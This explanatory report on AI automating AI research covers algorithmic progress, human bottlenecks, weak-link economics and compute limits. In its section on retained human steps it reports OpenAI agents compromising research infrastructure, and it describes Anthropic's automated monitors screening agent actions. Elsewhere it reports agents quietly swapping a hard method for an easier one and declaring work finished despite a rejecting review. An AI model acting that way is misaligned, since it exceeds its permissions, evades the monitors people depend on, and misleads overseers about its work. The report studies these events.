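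Millidge says he has no detailed evidence and is relying on experience in the field. He proposes training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year, with the same compute each time, to see whether the change in design or in data matters more. Another explanation for the rapid gains is that larger training runs got more out of algorithms such as the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design and found that the transformers' advantage grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when training compute rose 30-fold. But these experiments measured how well models predict text, so they provide little evidence about how much specialised data helps with other tasks. Epoch AI concludes that both explanations matter, and that better data more easily explains why models recently improved without much growth in training compute.

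Even if most progress comes from data, people needn't always be the source. AlphaZero generated all its own training games, and it is hard to say whether its success was due to better data or a better algorithm. Models can also learn from other models. DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97 percent of the original's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. But DistilBERT learned from a model that already existed, and imitation alone would not have made it much better than that model. Further improvement requires some way to tell which of a model's own attempts are better, which is again the problem of scoring.

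Human data is therefore least likely to limit progress in fields such as programming, where a machine can check the answer. Better algorithms may also learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that attributes most algorithmic progress to this effect, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

In fields such as biology, experiments depend on cells or patients, which a model can't speed up by making more attempts. Real-world feedback is often slow, noisy and expensive. So a training loop that works well for programming may help little in medicine.

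The loop may still continue despite this, because AI can improve AI software without knowing how to run a hospital or a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for algorithmic efficiency to keep accelerating.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how well gains in algorithmic efficiency carry over to them. In the model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the combined strength of the feedback loops is above 1. Suppose it is 1.1, but each 1 percent rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. The figure for broad capabilities is then 1.1 minus 0.3, or 0.8, which is below 1. AI would get better at improving algorithms at an accelerating rate, while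 progress in broad capabilities would slow down.

Gains on checkable tasks can also help elsewhere, since better programming helps almost every industry and the skills models learn from these tasks may carry over to other work. But an intelligence explosion limited to narrow capabilities would be much less useful for making hardware. Even with better algorithms, engineers at a chip factory still have to make chips and measure them to find out whether a new manufacturing process works.

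## Which steps of AI research still need people?

At the leading AI companies in 2026, AI writes most of the code, runs many of the experiments and fixes much of what breaks. People still choose the research questions, judge the results and decide what to scale up. This division of work changed quickly during the year, and most of the evidence for it comes from the companies.

### What the companies measure

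The broadest measure is an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. It uses a scale Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

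Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 percent for March, so almost all of the rise took place within five months. By August, more than 90 percent of the work had reached AL3 or above. At least 64 percent was at AL3, where people direct the AI closely, so this was still the most common arrangement. None of the work had reached AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and deploy it alone.

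Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

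OpenAI uses a different milestone, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has now reached this milestone by its own measurements. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks.

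People also had to help with the tasks themselves. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents nevertheless ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the researchers' working time. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, because an agent can finish a week's work in an hour or spend a day on a dead end.

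### Setting direction

OpenAI, following Epoch AI, divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. It sorted its coding agents' output into these phases and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That share may understate AI's influence on planning, since a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities.

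Anthropic describes a similar division of labour, in which people supply the goal and Claude can increasingly work out the method. The company thinks people are still better "for now" at choosing which problems matter.

How much relying on people to set research direction limits progress depends on how much good direction matters. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, people could spend nearly all their time on direction while AI does the rest, and each researcher could steer far more work than before. On this view, AI research would keep speeding up for some time even if Claude never acquired good research taste.

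Each person can oversee more work, but the extra work may not be as valuable. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and a bad choice now sets many agents to work on the wrong thing.

### Proposing ideas

AI is better at suggesting ways to answer a question than at choosing the question. The most direct test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had written both papers and submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble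 its training data.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate funds for chips, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the result as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections. But they found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and noticed that these resembled their own early approaches.

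*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that needed people to do more of the selecting. Trehan and Chopra used six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Code writing and running the programs. One agent generated ideas by combining pairs of papers. Trehan and Chopra then asked the researchers who wrote those papers which ideas were good and feasible, and chose four to pursue. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

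The successful paper explained why one method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules doesn't work. Trehan and Chopra estimated that AI had done at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing, but only 50 to 95 percent of the work on the hypothesis. People had defined the area in which the agents searched for ideas.

### Writing code

AI has taken over writing code more completely than any other step. Anthropic could trace to Claude over 80 percent of the lines it added to its production code in May 2026. Its leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be too low even for production code, because the tracing is incomplete and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

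The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

People still describe what they want and correct the agent when it goes wrong, though less often than before. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A task counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Another copy of Claude judged this, so the rate depends on how well Claude detects its own failures.

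### Launching and watching experiments

An agent that writes good code can still fail to run an experiment. In one of Trehan and Chopra's failed projects, the agent was supposed to test a new way of planning in a simulated world. When the training run hit a time limit after 1 percent of its steps, the agent replaced the method with a simpler, standard one, and so no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra repeatedly saw agents treat a slow or difficult run as an error and switch to something easier.

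Their agents used models from 2025. The newer agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments and completed all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to repair a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found the cause and fixed it. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

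OpenAI's records also show agents taking on this work. Monitoring runs was one of the uses of agents that grew most noticeably between January and August 2026. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Agents don't account for all of this increase, because OpenAI's stock of chips also grew a lot over the same period.

Agents are still poor at managing time and money. Both main runs in the Kirgis study ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected it. When the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Most of the money was gone by the time it began testing its best candidate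 on a larger scale.

### Debugging

Finding out why something broke used to take up much of a researcher's day, and agents now do a lot of it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and it confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days this work would normally take.

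OpenAI also has evidence from everyday work, which matters because a company can pick its best examples. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to make up the difference.

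AI research still needs people to fix some bugs. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days. Even if such bugs are rare, experienced staff are hard to replace because one unfixed bug can hold up a whole training run.

### Interpreting results and changing course

The agents in the Kirgis study failed mainly at this step. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the first results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent the remaining days writing a paper about that.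 Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again from scratch, though both had the time and tools to do so.

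If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal for work that no program can score. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. Both of the papers reviewed deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Agents do much better when they have a reliable score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

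These agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses, so they did more than adjust settings. But they could see after each experiment whether their score had gone up, while the agents in the Kirgis study had to judge their own progress. The budgets also differed, so having a score may not fully explain the difference in results.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. In real sessions from January to March 2026, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April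 2026.

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers take a weak step one time in five, the two results together imply that Claude would have the better suggestion about 29 percent of the time. For that figure to exceed 50 percent, researchers would have to choose badly about two times in three.

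Claude's suggestions could still be useful even if a smaller share of them were good, because a researcher who can recognise a better idea can use the good ones and ignore the rest. But she has to read them all and make the final judgement herself.

### How much do the failures prove?

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

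The comparison with people is also incomplete. The original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more computing time, and no human team tried to answer the questions in six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused and the main complaints were about their reasoning. That is plausible for these agents, but we still don't know how much better a skilled researcher would have done under the same conditions.

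Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in an independent ranking of model capability in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so Opus 4.8 may be a poor guide to what the best agents could do by the end of 2026. But the failures persisted with GPT-5.6 Sol, though that agent did find a real-world dataset for its tests instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

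It is also unclear whether AI companies need much open-ended research. A conference paper has to be original, but a company may get most of its progress from many small, measurable improvements. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If only a small part is, agents could contribute a great deal even if they can't write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

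### Deciding what to scale up

A method that works in a small trial may fail in a large model, so someone must decide which results justify a more expensive test. In Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap in their experiments, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale. A company that had built the method into its next large training run because of those experiments could have wasted a lot of compute.

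At OpenAI, people decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up. AI may be able to help them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But the company also has to weigh each idea against other uses of the same chips, and this depends on its plans and finances as well as on science.

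### Reviewing the work

When AI takes over one step, people often have more to do at the next. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week reviewing colleagues' changes. If everyone produces eight times as much code, reviewing it at the same speed and with the same care takes 32 hours a week.

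Anthropic has responded by automating part of the review too. Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. Anthropic tested this tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it can't yet replace other checks because it would have missed the rest.

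Anthropic has gone further in automating the supervision of its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system screened each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flags around 100,000 transcripts for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

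No company could employ enough people to review everything that 30,000 agents do, so people would have to rely on AI monitors to flag problems. This oversight is only as good as the monitors, because people never see the problems that the monitors miss. Chan and colleagues consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee.

### Steps that people keep on purpose

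Companies want a person to be responsible for approving a training run or a release, even though a model could easily recommend a decision, and perhaps a good one. Unlike the need for human help with a difficult bug, a rule that a person must approve the next training run would not disappear just because AI got better.

OpenAI used this kind of control in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its new model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI then required its staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments.

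These decisions slowed work on Astra but didn't leave the chips idle. In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI's reinforcement learning teams gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the amount they gave to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A human decision to stop one project may therefore redirect research more than slow it, unless the decision also covers other uses of the chips.

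Companies can also limit what their models do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately restricted its ability to do advanced AI research. Measuring automation with the public version will underestimate what the model can do without those restrictions.

Whether people keep these steps depends partly on competition. Each approval takes time, so a company that skips it may get ahead of its rivals. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. Such rules could preserve human approval even where a company would prefer to drop it.

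The same step can need people for both reasons. Engineers review code because automated tools miss bugs and because the company wants someone to answer for what it deploys. Better tools weaken only the first reason. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it aims for that system to work under human supervision too.

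## How much does one human step slow the rest?

A research team that hands most of its work to AI still has to wait for the steps that people do. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI does 90 of those hours of work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the researcher finishes the project in 10.9 hours, about 9.2 times as fast as before.

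Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 99 of the 100 hours instead of 90, the gain is about 50-fold. Infinitely fast AI would raise the gain only to 10-fold with 90 hours automated and 100-fold with 99. Once AI is fast, automating another hour of human work therefore helps more than making the AI faster. With 90 hours automated, doubling the AI's speed raises the gain from 9.2-fold to 9.6-fold, while automating five of the remaining ten hours raises it to 16.8-fold.

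### Can more of one kind of work replace another?

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. A real team can change the mix. If code and small trial runs cost almost nothing, it can test fifty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which two to test. How far this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If people and AI each stay at their own steps, the team's output rises by a factor of

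[(1 − p) + p × s^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a kind of average of the speeds of all the steps, and a lower σ gives the slow steps more weight. At σ = 1 the formula becomes s^p, and at σ = 0 the slowest step alone determines the output. The table shows the results when AI does 90 percent of the work 100 times faster. In the last column, the people whose work AI has taken over join the remaining steps, which then have ten times the staff.

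| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if people stay at their steps | Gain if people move to the remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 53 times |
| 1 | 63 times | 79 times |

An elasticity of zero describes a team in which each experiment needs an hour of a senior researcher's judgement and nothing can replace that hour. However much code AI writes, the same researchers can approve only as many experiments as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra experiments partly make up for scarce judgement, but each one helps less than the last, and output can't rise more than tenfold without more people. At 1, output has no ceiling, and each doubling of the automated work raises it by 87 percent.

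The figure of 9.2 therefore fits both a lone researcher who needs a fixed mix of work but moves on as soon as a step is done, and a team whose members never change jobs but can partly replace one kind of work with another. Real teams are probably somewhere between the two columns. A programmer who no longer writes code can review it, but may be much worse than the head of research at choosing what to study.

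### The case for weak links

Economists call a step that limits the whole process a weak link. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as a continuation of automation, with machines taking over one task after another. They argued that the tasks not yet automated may hold back growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

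Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. He also notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than they had in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen by the same factor.

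Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the argument to research. About two thirds of research spending goes to people and the rest to equipment, materials and buildings. With an elasticity of 0.5, making the non-human third infinitely productive would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do just half of the non-human tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

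The gains are much larger if AI also takes over human tasks. Progress could be up to 4 times faster if infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of them, and up to 225 times faster if it took over 90 percent. The 225-fold speedup is far above Amdahl's limit of 10 because the laboratory can move its budget to the remaining human tasks. Those tasks took only a fifteenth of the old budget, so the laboratory can now spend 15 times as much on them. Unlimited output from all the other tasks gives another factor of 15. This assumes that the laboratory can hire enough people at the same wages. Even infinitely capable AI would have to take over roughly half of all human research tasks before a tenfold speedup became possible.

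The elasticity of 0.5 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where it was about the median. That study compared research teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing people with machines. Benjamin Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, has not sped up nearly as much. He expects weaker limits in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. AI research may resemble software design, except that it needs experiments.

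Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links mattered in the past. They calculate that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. The result is preliminary and depends on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated and when.

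If it is roughly right, it supports both sides of the argument. Better machines added little to growth while they were confined to the same tasks, as the weak-link argument predicts, but most of the growth came from businesses giving machines new tasks. When Jones and Tonetti extend the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their model produces infinite income around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

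### What if the set of human tasks keeps shrinking?

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that it treats the human share of the work as fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with a human share that shrinks as AI improves, but never reaches zero. The number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Better AI then speeds up research through two channels:

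- *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- *Efficiency* is how much work a given amount of inference compute delivers on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

The model uses the growth equation from earlier, in which λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the human share by μ (mu) percent. Progress then keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

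λ × η > β

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The first condition concerns the supply of AI labour. When AI learns a new task, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so the supply of labour doesn't grow. If 10 people work alongside AI that can do the work of 90, together they can do the work of at most 100 researchers, whatever share of the tasks AI can do. Efficiency gains let the same chips do the work of more researchers, much as population growth adds workers to an economy.

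The second condition concerns the ceiling that human tasks impose. With unlimited AI labour, and with people free to move to the remaining tasks, research effort can reach at most

L / (human share)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of researchers. At σ = 0.5, a human share of 10 percent puts the ceiling at 100 times the effort of the researchers alone. Halving the share to 5 percent raises the ceiling to 400 times. The ceiling can therefore rise fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even though AI never does all the research.

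Tadepalli estimates the speed of the first channel by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research staff. Efficiency at a fixed level of performance has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading developers about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, and any return above 1 satisfies the condition. The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's tasks are spread across lengths, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the growth that came from larger training runs, the return is 3.45.

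On these figures, the shrinking set of human tasks is less of a problem than the cost of running AI. But both estimates are rough. In simulations that varied the inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold between sources.

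The capability estimate assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, so the last human tasks are always the longest. The simulations don't account for short tasks that are hard to automate. Choosing a research question, for example, may take a person an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they are poor examples of this kind of work.

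The figure of 60 percent comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling automates about 30 percent of the remaining human work. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. The capability return stays above 1 when either figure is set to its lowest value, but drops to about 0.5 when both are.

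A rule that people must do certain work would also stop the human share from shrinking. If 1 percent of research stayed human permanently, acceleration would eventually stop, but perhaps only after a very large increase in research effort. The limit would be 100 times the researchers' own effort at σ = 0, and 10,000 times at σ = 0.5. Both figures assume that all the researchers can do the work reserved for people. If only a few people may approve a training run, the limit could be much lower.

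### Growth spurts

Even when AI does speed up its own development, the acceleration may not last. In the growth spurts described earlier, AI can improve only one of two processes that training needs. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, Cunningham and colleagues give overall efficiency A as

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1 percent improvement in one process raises overall efficiency by roughly 1 percent multiplied by that process's share of the total cost. As AI makes the processes it performs cheaper, their share falls, and further improvements to them raise overall efficiency less.

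Suppose AI can improve the process that accounts for 90 percent of the cost, but not the process that accounts for the rest. The efficiency of the first process doubles in 12 months, then in 9, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Overall efficiency grows by about 5 percent a month at first and by 6.5 percent during the third doubling. Growth then falls to about 3 percent a month during the seventh, although AI is improving the first process faster than ever. By the end of that doubling, after about three and a half years, the process that AI cannot improve makes up more than 90 percent of the cost.

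For the first two years, this would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion, so a few months of faster progress are weak evidence that acceleration will last. Another spurt could follow if AI learned to improve the second process.

A spurt can also end when the technology can't be improved any further. Suppose a program accounts for a fifth of the cost of training and can at most double in speed. Making it as fast as possible would cut the total cost by only 10 percent. Automating more human work wouldn't raise this limit, though a new method that didn't need the program might avoid it.

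### How to find the weak links

The most useful evidence would be a record of how much staff time each research task takes and how much of the task AI can do. Anthropic's automation index is close to this. According to Tadepalli, it divides the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time, but Anthropic has published only the totals. Ratings for each task would show whether the human share is shrinking for every task or has stopped shrinking for a few essential ones.

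Spending can also help identify bottlenecks. In Benjamin Jones's model, when the elasticity of substitution is below 1, making existing machines more productive shifts the budget towards people. If AI became much cheaper for the work it could already do, but staff took up a growing share of a company's research budget, human work would probably be the bottleneck. But companies are also giving AI new tasks, which shifts spending towards AI, so total spending on each isn't enough to tell whether human work is the bottleneck.

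Queues are a more direct sign of a bottleneck, as with human code review at Anthropic. A company could test whether a step limits its research by giving randomly chosen teams more help with that step and comparing how much useful research they finish with what other teams finish. If extra reviewers made no difference, review would not be the bottleneck, even if the reviewers were busy.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest running trials to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model, and interviewing staff about where AI falls short. They would also track which kinds of algorithm improve most with AI's help. If new architectures, which are expensive to test, improved no faster than before while other algorithms did, that would point to a temporary growth spurt.

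## Would experiments and training runs limit automated researchers?

Suppose AI takes over every research task at a company, including choosing which questions to study, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. People are no longer a bottleneck, but the automated researchers still need compute to test their ideas and to train a better model using the good ones. They also have to wait for the experiments and training runs to finish.

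If a company with 2,000 researchers gained 20 million automated ones, each researcher would have about one ten-thousandth as much compute for experiments as before. They would have even less once some of the same chips were used to run the automated researchers. This competition for chips has already begun. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

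### Where the chips go now

Final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar proportion for OLMo 3, an open family of models. If OpenAI had used the rest of its research and development compute for experiments, it could have run about nine that were each as large as all the final runs combined, or about 900 that were each 1 percent of that size.

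A company therefore can't free much compute for experiments by cutting back on final training runs. Even eliminating them would leave only 11 percent more compute for everything else. If experiments are the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to learn more from each one.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

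Whitfill and Wu looked at how four developers responded to changing prices: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use more than 1 percent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, with headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

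The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. They then repeated the calculation, assuming that useful experiments must grow with a company's largest models. The input then became the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute needed for a full training run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

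The result reverses because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages double and the price of one operation falls to a quarter, but a frontier experiment needs 40 times as many operations, so it costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company now spends a larger share of its budget on compute. If we measure compute in operations, the company has shifted its spending towards something that became cheaper relative to staff, as companies do with substitutes. But the experiments it runs with that compute became more expensive relative to staff, and spending a larger share on them anyway suggests that the company can't easily do without them.

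Neither estimate is reliable. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should have made little difference, so the drop from 2.58 to −0.10 counts against the first estimate. It also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test. The frontier estimate stayed near or below zero in all their tests.

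But the frontier estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much for research as for training, partly because Epoch counts only final runs as training. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio were constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed, and if that number did change, the estimate could be badly wrong.

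### What a compute bottleneck does to r

Ho and Whitfill consider a case between these two results, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Extra researchers then always help, but the size of the gain depends on how research spending is divided between compute and staff. OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. After some adjustments, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds. Doubling the number of researchers on the same chips then multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26 percent, and r must be multiplied by one third.

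This lowers their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. They also suggest calculating r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, and they estimate that training efficiency grew about 3-fold. These figures give an r of about 0.95, or 0.3 after the adjustment. Epoch AI has since suggested that software efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. With 10-fold growth, the adjusted r would still be only about 0.67.

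The loop could still accelerate if better software made researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency has the same effect as two doublings of the workforce, the adjusted figures double too. The highest of the three central estimates is then about 1.3 and the lowest 0.8. After the compute adjustment, an explosion therefore depends on how much more a smarter researcher can do with the same experiments.

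### Could experiments become cheaper?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much unlimited researchers could speed up progress with a fixed stock of chips, assuming equal weights for compute and labour. The last column of the table applies the same formula with a weight of two thirds on compute, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate.

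| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up if compute's weight is one half | Maximum speed-up if it is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
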